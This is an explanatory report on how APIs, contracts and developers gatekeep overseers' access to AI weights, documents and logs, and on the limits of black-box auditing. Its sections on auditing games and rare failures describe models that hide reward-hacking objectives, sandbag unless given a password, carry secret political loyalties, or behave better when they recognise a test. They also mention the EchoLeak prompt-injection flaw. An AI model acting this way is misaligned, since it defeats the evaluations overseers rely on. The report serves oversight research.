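# How Intermediaries Control Overseers' Access to AI Model Information

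## What overseers need to see and who stands in between

AI oversight is the checking of AI developers by people outside the company. These overseers include regulators, government testing institutes, private evaluators, courts and academic researchers. Most of what they check concerns large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build the most capable models keep almost everything about them on their own machines, so overseers have to ask for information. It usually reaches them through an intermediary, meaning anyone or anything the information must pass through. This could be a programming interface (API) that the developer runs, a document portal, a contract, a legal department, or another public agency with the right to look first. An intermediary is gatekeeping when it uses its position to grant, refuse, delay or filter access, or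 to limit what the overseer may say afterwards.

When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public about AI accountability, commenters named lack of access to system components as one of the chief barriers, according to the agency's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024). More than two years later, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading developers still largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public learns.

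### Weights, documents and logs

An overseer needs a model's weights, or at least some way of working with them, to find out what the model could do. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model produces as it runs, and gradients measure how the result would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) surveys what an auditor can do with these internals. One method is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. Fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can undo much of a model's safety training and expose harmful abilities that ordinary questions never brought out.

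Auditors can also examine what the model represents internally. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Questioning it may or may not turn up examples. But if no classifier can tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot has little information to tailor its answers to, which is better evidence that it doesn't pander than many inoffensive transcripts would be. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for this remain imperfect.

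Documentation shows what went into a model, what the developer's own tests found, and what the developer did about the findings. It also affects how overseers interpret test results. For example, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) discusses the attention GPT-4 received for drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a code language for diagrams. The result is less impressive if the training data included many such drawings, and at least one public web thread collects TikZ animals.

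Overseers need logs most for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a payment account. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers to keep an agent's prompts, the outside material it read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each. Their test case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could extract confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories described the attack but did not establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the logs, the reasoning text and the change records for Microsoft's defences. The reasoning text would not be conclusive, because what a model writes does not always match the process behind its answer.

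None of the three can replace the others. Overseers could not learn from a complete set of weights that the company had seen a warning in its own tests and released the model anyway, or from flawless documents what an agent did on a customer's server on a particular day.

### Levels of access

Auditors describe types of access to a model with terms adapted from software testing. With black-box access, an overseer can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities of the model's possible next words or its reasoning text. White-box access lets the overseer inspect or use the model's weights, activations and gradients. Outside-the-box access, a term Casper and colleagues introduced, covers information around the model, such as training data, code, documentation, logs and internal test results.

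*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. This access yields evidence about the specific system under audit, and an auditor can query a model repeatedly, which is hard to do with a company's hiring managers. The paper also treats the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the auditor tests the same model the public gets, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could swap versions between the test and the release. Even if the versions match, an auditor can prove that a failure exists by producing one, but cannot prove that none exists with any finite number of queries without further assumptions.

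Labels such as "black-box" and "white-box" also leave out time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate three things that a developer can grant in different amounts: access to the model, information about it, and time to work. They divide the information into training data, deployment settings, internal tests and safety measures, and grade each from minimal to comprehensive. For internal tests, the lowest grade is a bare assertion about the results, the middle grade adds a description of methods and sample sizes, and the highest provides the full reports and transcripts. They then combine model access, information and time into three overall access levels.

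| Level | Access to the model | Information, for example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | The model's standing instructions; topics excluded from training data; assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds output probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Adds detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
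| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets | Adds full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to reasoning text as black-box, and they count some fine-tuning as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. An evaluator who reports "black-box access" should therefore list what that included.

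The 20 days come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. The researchers matched AL1, AL2 and AL3 to the Code's grades of good practice based on their own interpretation, and they concede that others may read the Code differently. The access evaluators get in practice has fallen well short of even the lowest level. In 2025, the private evaluator Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box testing on any closed model.

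More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, is very hard to find by questioning a model, even for an evaluator who has the complete training data. An evaluator with one week will not finish reading a large set of internal reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside testing still ran through an API in September 2026, and argues that evaluators should have employee-like access inside the company.

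### Regulator, intermediary, target

Political scientists had a theory of go-betweens before AI auditors needed one. The usual picture of regulation has two parties, a regulator that makes rules and a target that must follow them. Abbott and Levi-Faur (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, writing with Duncan Snidal, put a third party in the middle:

regulator → intermediary → target

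A regulator turns to an intermediary for something it lacks, such as staff in the field, expertise, independence, or access. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has too few inspectors to check all imported food, so it relies on private auditors. Information passes from the regulated party to the intermediary and then to the regulator, and the intermediary can filter it or add to it.

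The danger is capture, in which one party dominates another so much that the other can no longer do its job freely. A target can capture an intermediary, most easily when the target pays the intermediary and can choose among competitors. An intermediary can capture a regulator that depends on its expertise. A regulator can also keep a compliant intermediary to appear to be acting. A factory in Karachi burned down in 2012, soon after accredited private auditors had certified it. In a follow-up article, *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stressed how much depends on who selects the intermediary, and how.

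AI oversight fits this model awkwardly. In the standard case, the regulator brings in an intermediary to extend its own reach. AI developers often supply the intermediaries themselves, by running the interface, staffing the legal department and picking the evaluator. These intermediaries belong to the developer from the start, so it doesn't need to capture them. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews proposals to use cloud companies that rent out computing power as more detached intermediaries. They could check their customers' identities, keep records of large AI projects and help verify and enforce the rules. However, some cloud companies also build AI models, which weakens the case for their independence.

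### Five uses of the position

The most direct way for an intermediary to control access is to refuse it. Bucknall and colleagues note that where evaluation is voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline to take part without consequence.

Delay can have the same effect as a refusal. An evaluator with only a few days can run ready-made tests but has no time to build new ones or rerun those that failed. Evidence can also be lost during a delay. Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, according to Ezell and colleagues, so an investigator whose request took six weeks to clear could find that the records had already been deleted.

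An intermediary that filters passes on only part of the material. OpenAI, for example, assured the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This filter was about as narrow as possible, since METR learned only a yes-or-no answer. Kalkar and colleagues recount a case from Michigan, where the state's auditor general wanted data on an algorithmic system at the unemployment agency. The agency relied on an outside contractor, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests. With two intermediaries involved, the auditor general did not receive credible, complete and timely data, and the later audits suffered.

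The fourth use, watching the overseer, deserves more attention than it gets. A developer that hosts the API can in principle see every question an evaluator asks. Test questions can then leak into training, which is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test and never on the fully held-out one. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which the cars' software detected the official test from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and weakened the emission controls whenever no test was under way. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse any developer of exploiting this. Watching can also help evaluators. After one early audit, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped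 the evaluators find more if it had known their methods.

Finally, an intermediary can restrict what evaluators publish. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host independent evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues already describe tensions over what those evaluators may publish. Such a restriction can cancel the benefit of access that the developer granted earlier, because readers cannot tell whether the evaluators found no problems or a finding was left out.

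### Fifty logs out of a thousand

Suppose a developer holds 1,000 incident logs and an overseer sees 50 of them, none of which is serious. The number of serious incidents that could be among the other 950 depends heavily on who chose the 50.

Suppose first that the overseer drew the 50 at random. Let p be the share of all logs that are serious. One random log is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all 50 are harmless with probability (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a sample would turn up only one time in twenty:

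(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The overseer can report with 95% confidence that at most about 58 of the 1,000 logs, or 6%, are serious. The formula treats the draws as independent; an exact calculation for 1,000 logs gives 56. Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial records no side effects, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a simple expression that works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 9%. To lower it to 1% at 95% confidence, the overseer would need roughly 300 clean logs.

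If the developer chose the 50 logs, the formula no longer applies. All 950 unseen logs could be serious, because a company with 50 trivial incidents and 950 serious ones could hand over the same folder.

Even partial control over which logs the overseer sees considerably weakens what a sample can show. If the developer first sets aside 200 logs as confidential and lets the overseer draw at random from the other 800, the 6% bound covers only the 800. All 200 withheld logs could be serious, so the upper bound for the full 1,000 rises to about 245 serious logs.

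The US regulator of financial auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, defines sampling in *AS 2315* as testing only some items in order to judge the whole. An earlier version of the standard said that every item should have a chance of being selected. For AI, that means the overseer needs a complete list of the logs before sampling any. If a developer will not provide one, Kalkar and colleagues would let the evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that the developer cannot pass by withholding material.

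### Why developers hold things back

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access, and the most serious is theft of the weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can train away its safeguards. Securing the weights file does not remove the risk, because even grey-box access can leak information. Researchers have worked out details of a commercial model's architecture from its output probabilities.

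Trade secrets are another concern. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns a training method saves considerable money. Evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how between them. Casper and colleagues doubt that auditors pose a special danger here, since AI companies often hire each other's researchers.

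Logs raise a different problem because they contain other people's conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in the first incident report and giving fuller ones to investigators who ask. Staff time is probably the easiest of the reasons to deal with. Staff have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise visitors, and Charnock and colleagues propose standard terms and a single liaison to limit this work.

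When a developer refuses a request for access, outsiders cannot tell its motive from the refusal alone. Secrecy about training data protects users, but it also shields the company from copyright claims. Charnock and colleagues add that developers may worry about evaluators uncovering improprieties. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and want someone to adjudicate when a developer objects to a particular request. Kalkar and colleagues would give the job to an arbitration authority with binding powers and require the developer to propose an alternative. Bucknall and colleagues, however, warn that a badly drafted legal duty to give evaluators access could make models significantly less secure.

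## Testing a model only through its programming interface

An evaluator who has only an API gets an account key and the name of a model. They write a prompt or take one from a standard test set, send it, and receive text, which a person, a script or a second model then scores. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times, with different wordings and longer conversations, and reports how often the model did something it shouldn't have. Besides ready-made tests, Casper and colleagues list several kinds of attack that need only queries. Auditors can write hostile prompts by hand, let a program find them by trial and error, or reuse prompts that worked on another model.

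A tester using only the API cannot see much of what happens between the prompt and the reply. The developer's system may add standing instructions (the system prompt), filter the input and output, and send the request to one of several models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine developers and found that none of the APIs disclosed how it had routed a request. Developers often withhold the model's raw reasoning text and return a summary or only the answer.

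Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter in front of the model. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access cannot study the two separately. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter.

### The argument against relying on queries

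Casper and colleagues point out that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Evaluators have to choose the prompts they think matter, and tests built this way have missed backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, while an auditor with only an API has to guess, or estimate the gradients from a great many queries. Researchers computed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the weights of open models, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed models.

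Asking a model to explain itself doesn't make up for the limits of testing only through the interface, because its explanation, like its reasoning text, can misrepresent how it reached an answer. A developer that has seen the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Casper and colleagues concluded that deeper access allows far more scrutiny, and that every audit report should state what access the auditors had. Their paper surveys techniques but doesn't measure how much an API-only audit misses. They had little to measure in early 2024, since the known voluntary audits of leading closed models had used black-box access and limited documentation.

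### Auditing games

One way to measure the gap is to hide an objective in a model and see which auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers gave it 52 false beliefs about what reward models favour, such as recipes with chocolate in them, and then trained it to hide what it was doing, according to *Diff Mining* (2026). Four teams investigated the model and three found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), cite the exercise as evidence on access, because auditors with the weights and training data found the objective while the team limited to the API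 did not.

The result is consistent with Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team was limited to the API. That team also lacked the training data, so nobody can tell from the game how much of the difference came from access to the weights.

Researchers have since rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. This has let others try new tools on it, though they have not rerun the contest between teams. In a simple baseline test for *Split Personality Training* (2026), the rebuilt model never admitted to gaming its reward. According to the paper, outside reviewers cannot spot the planted preferences from outputs alone, because the preferences are invented and look like ordinary quirks of style. Tools that need more than text found more. *Diff Mining* compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after a round of training, and it found words related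 to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) used a small trained add-on to make the model describe its own habits. This revealed 16 of the 52, but the model never stated that it was trying to maximise reward scores.

Auditors did badly in a later game even though they had more than API access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an AISI-led project, studied sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but could have distracting habits, such as piling up double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and the models' activations. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three honest models.

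The auditors had relied too much on transcripts and prompting. The models' activations gave better clues but also produced false alarms. In another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, the team judged two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance every time. It sometimes also raised the other models' scores, so auditors could remove sandbagging more reliably than identify it. The researchers could not estimate a general detection rate from so few models and one team of auditors.

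Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat a search as often as needed. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best result, 58%, came from a black-box tool in which a helper model wrote many fragments of raw text and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped the agent on some models and made it worse on others. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

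This result supports API-only auditing only if the API allows more than ordinary chat. The tools that made the difference in this experiment were raw text completion and prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. The developer decides whether the API accepts either. A company could therefore give an evaluator "black-box access" and still rule out both, without withholding any activations it had promised.

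White-box tools have had mixed results elsewhere too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three tools tested helped an auditing agent find planted racial biases, but one of them lowered the agent's recovery score for planted age biases by 0.21. That tool alters activations to steer the model's answers.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked what an auditor could do with more queries or computing power if the developer won't give access to the model's internals. They trained a probe, a small neural network that carries out the audit, and varied three resources: how far into the model the probe had access, the number of queries, and the probe's size, which they used as a measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds. Combinations with equal scores form a line, like a contour on a map, and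 where the line slopes, an auditor can trade one resource for another.

They did this for three kinds of audit:

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
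| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, activations at six depths |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and compute | Access | Access, up to the first visible layer of activations |

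If a hiring model recommends 60% of men and 50% of women, its fairness gap is 0.10, and an auditor can estimate that gap from the recommendations alone. Seeing inside the model reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on the records of stroke patients and planted a flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. GPT-6 Astra, which audited the models, could only ask them for predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 15 minutes. Giving it the weights of two unflawed networks hardly improved its descriptions of them. But of the 1,089 reported problems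 that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because they were real but too small to count, and 15% were not in the model at all.

*Computation, not weight access* (2026), which tested small clinical networks, concludes that vendors would not have to disclose weights for routine audits of this kind. That seems right for a model with a few dozen inputs. Liu and Yang's model took 25 facts about a patient, and an auditor can test the possible combinations of those facts far more thoroughly than everything someone might type to a chatbot.

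Goyal and colleagues measured how well the probes detected manipulated answers using AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the auditor had only the model's yes-or-no predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or amount of compute. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra queries improved detection little.

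The pattern makes sense because a manipulated answer is a plausible answer to some other question. The auditor needs something that ties the answer to the input, and a prediction alone doesn't provide it. But the gains add up to an average of only about 0.7 even with all the layers visible, so access was necessary in this experiment but far from sufficient.

The lie-detection probes got most of the benefit of internal access from one layer of activations. The layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts did not usually make up for missing activations, though they could on Mistral. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. With the reply text alone, scores ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule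 about access that suits one model may not suit another.

These scores fell sharply on kinds of lie the probes had not seen. The researchers trained the probes on lies the models had been instructed to tell. With full access and all the data, the probes scored 0.99 on such lies, but they averaged 0.67 on unseen kinds, and on one of these Llama's and Mistral's probes did no better than chance. Adding training transcripts tended to lower the scores on unseen kinds slightly, perhaps because the probes learned the peculiarities of the lies they were trained on. An overseer doesn't know in advance how a model will lie, so a real audit would probably score closer to 0.67.

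The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers that Goyal and colleagues trained on artificial data. Each classifier took five numbers as input, including the group a person belongs to, and had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. The first hidden layer uses 32 numbers to represent five, so it may keep nearly everything about the input, and a mismatch between question and answer could be much harder to find in a large language model. The probes also learned from more than a thousand models with known answers, which no overseer of a commercial system has. The contour charts show the best of 64 runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. The experiment covered activations but not training data or fine-tuning, which gave auditors some of their clearest successes in other studies.

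### Failures too rare to show up

Some failures escape an API test simply because they are rare. The calculation is the one that applied to randomly drawn logs. If a model fails once in 100,000 queries and an evaluator sends 10,000, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

If a model fails about once in 100,000 queries, an evaluator who sends it 10,000 queries will see no failures about 90% of the time. The evaluator would need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. After 10,000 queries with no failures, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model fails less than about once in 3,300 queries. At the true rate, a service that handles ten million queries a day would produce about 100 failures every day.

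The calculation assumes that the evaluator's prompts are a fair sample of what the public sends. Evaluators usually try to do better by targeting weak spots. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of prompts rises, so the researchers could forecast failures for up to about a thousand times more queries than they had tested. But such a forecast needs some signal to extrapolate from, and prompts that are not close to a hidden trigger may provide none.

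In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small and mid-sized models to favour one politician in particular circumstances and act normally otherwise, then tested how well auditors could detect this. Five black-box techniques detected nothing when the auditors did not know which politician the model favoured, even if they knew the circumstances. When the auditors knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most stayed at or near zero. Checking the training data with a monitoring model worked better. It could pick out the harmful examples, although its precision fell as the researchers mixed in more ordinary text. Evaluators with only API access normally cannot see the training data.

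Test results are even less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that capable models may recognise an evaluator's attacks and behave better than they otherwise would, in which case a lack of failures is weak evidence that the model is safe. The failure rate in the test would then be lower than the rate in public use, and more queries of the same sort would not correct the error. The paper recommends examining activations to see whether the model represents the difference between a test and real use, which an auditor cannot do through an ordinary API.

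### Catching altered answers

All these estimates assume that the developer gives the auditor the same answers the public would get. Most research on altered answers concerns fairness audits of classifiers, such as models that approve loans. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that if all of an auditor's evidence comes through one audit API, the auditor cannot detect manipulation when the altered answers meet the fairness threshold. The auditor then learns that the API complies, but learns nothing reliable about the platform behind it. To learn more, the auditor needs a second source of answers, even an incomplete one, and can then measure how often the two sources disagree.

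The number of cross-checks matters a great deal. Suppose that a developer has altered m of the n answers in an audit, and that the auditor can check k answers, chosen at random, against the real system. In a simplified form of the formula in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the chance of catching at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − m/n)^k

If the developer has altered 10 of 1,000 answers, checking 50 catches the manipulation about 40% of the time, and checking 300 catches it about 95% of the time. If the developer has altered 100, checking 50 is almost certain to find one. The paper also finds that hiding unfairness takes fewer altered answers when one of the groups in the audit is small, so an overseer should include plenty of cases from every group.

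Documents can reveal some manipulation that queries miss. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes editing a model's parameters by hand from training many models and presenting the most flattering one. Queries do not expose hand edits, but an auditor with the training data and code would find them. Cherry-picking is harder to detect because rerunning the code on the same data produces the chosen model again. The auditor will learn about the discarded models only if the developer disclosed the search.

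### Which model is answering

An overseer can end up testing the wrong model even if nobody cheats. Developers update models, system prompts and filters after release, often without changing the model's name. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter by default to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own API serves without it, so test results from one service may not hold for the other.

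Abraham and Bucknall checked whether an outsider could link a published safety evaluation to the model that an API serves. Seven of the nine developers published safety figures. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, but some of its figures were the highest scores across several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind the API was the one in the safety report. An API reply usually includes a model name, but the developer supplies that too. Outsiders knew even less about chatbots, because none of the seven developers that ran one alongside an API disclosed which dated version the chatbot used.

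One rater assigned the scores, though a co-author checked the evidence. The scores cover only public information, so a government institute with a private agreement may learn more. But academics and journalists depend on public information, and six of the nine developers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it.

Abraham and Bucknall want rules on which changes a developer must report. A jump in capability would require a new evaluation, and a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents. The developer would also have to log any change to a system prompt, filter or routing policy within a fixed period. Current duties tend to miss changes of this last kind because they mostly apply to the model itself.

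### Statistical tests for a substituted model

Without such records, an overseer can look for signs of a swap in the model's answers. The basic method, from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether their answers differ by more than chance would explain. It needs only the text of the answers. A typical test uses 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each from both the API and the copy. Another method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), takes one answer per prompt from the API and many from the trusted copy, typically 100, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. It then ranks the API's choice of words among the copy's. If both are the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly.

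These tests work poorly when a provider swaps the model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the first method did no better than chance once a different model answered 20% of requests. Differences in the software that runs a model could also produce false results.

*API-TAIL* (2026) handles partial swaps better. It scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. Honest providers choose different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, which shift all the scores together. The test corrects for this shift, then counts the answers that still look very surprising. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, it caught a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. On 26 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

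In all three settings that the test handled poorly, the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size. In one, the test caught no cases at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and only 7% of cases at 25% substitution with 200 requests. This is a problem for oversight because an overseer will often worry that the public is getting a slightly older or newer relative of the tested model. *CertClaim* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of coding agents, where existing methods either accused honest providers who had made permitted changes or missed models derived from the claimed one.

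Overseers can also monitor one endpoint over time, without needing a trusted copy of the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the API reported for the first piece of text in the reply. In some laboratory tests, comparing ten replies with ten earlier ones detected a single step of fine-tuning, though the method had more trouble with a lighter form of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

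The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, which they had no way to confirm. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details. Nearly all of the 37 affected open-weight models, and none appeared on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The test also cannot identify what changed, because either new hardware or a new model can shift the probabilities.

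Such testing also depends on what the provider allows. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned probabilities. In September 2025, a popular gateway to many models stopped accepting one-word requests for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, although OpenAI's own API still accepted them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using single output tokens, which any user can see.

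The most sensitive substitution tests need the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can run them on models such as Qwen and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, but not on closed models. For a closed model, *CertClaim* uses the developer's own endpoint as the trusted reference, and *KBF* (2026) likewise compares third-party resellers with the official API. This makes sense for a customer who suspects a reseller, but it is much less useful to a regulator who wants to check the developer, because the developer controls the reference.

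An overseer could compare the endpoint it received for testing with the public one, using ordinary accounts and prompts that look like normal traffic so that the provider cannot single out the tests. A mismatch would justify asking questions, though a different system prompt might explain it. If the results match, the overseer learns that the two endpoints behaved alike on those prompts that week, but it needs evidence from the developer to link either one to the model in a safety report. The hosting company Replicate already labels each model it serves with a fingerprint computed from the model's contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the model has not changed. Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs could provide a similar check for closed models, but only with the developer's cooperation.

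## Research interfaces, secure rooms and enclaves

Developers design their ordinary APIs for paying customers, and evaluators get only the access those customers get. Researchers have proposed several ways for outsiders to study a closed model in more depth without receiving a copy. Most build on structured access, which *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to prevent the user from doing harm with the system or evading the controls by modifying or copying it. OpenAI's API for GPT-3, which admitted approved users for approved purposes, was an early example.

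Shevlane was writing about how to release AI safely, not about oversight. A developer can let people use a model in some ways and not others without giving them the model file. The developer can also change the rules later or withdraw access, which is impossible once people have the file. Releasing only part of the file works badly. Microsoft researchers who worried about their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not generate text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

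Controls that keep out people who would misuse a model can also keep out overseers. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could upload a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer would run it and send back the results. Shevlane also answered the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, saying that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. Publishing the weights would let everyone use a model freely but give them no say over how others use it.

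### What researchers asked for

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to find out how much access safety researchers need. They collected 66 AI safety papers and recorded which models each one studied and how its researchers had accessed them. They also interviewed 12 AI researchers.

Researchers' access depended heavily on their employer. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used models that the company had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers used internal access, while ten used open models and five used an API. None of the 44 papers on alignment (making models behave as intended) or interpretability (working out what happens inside them) relied on an API alone. The sample leans towards industry because the search started from the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited those publications.

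A count of published papers also leaves out projects that researchers could not carry out. Seven interviewees, all at universities, said a lack of access could decide whether a project went ahead. Eight complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager mention one published paper that attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback. Its author later learned that the model had never had such training.

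They sorted access into five kinds: sampling answers, fine-tuning the model, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and obtaining related material such as training data. They then asked developers to build a "research API" with these functions:

- information about which model is answering, its size, its fine-tuning and its training data
- output probabilities, and a choice of methods for picking the next word
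- old versions that stay available after a new release
- fine-tuning, with an explanation of the method used
- families of related models that differ in size or training

The list leaves out weights and activations, although interpretability researchers said they needed both. In 2023 their tools were still too immature for the largest models.

Developers have given researchers some forms of access, mostly through their commercial APIs. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) found that many APIs allowed fine-tuning, in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation. OpenAI returned probabilities for the five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), and Google listed stable model versions and the dates it would withdraw them. Researchers often could not get access to model families, models without safety training, or the filters around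 a model. The leading developers did not share training data.

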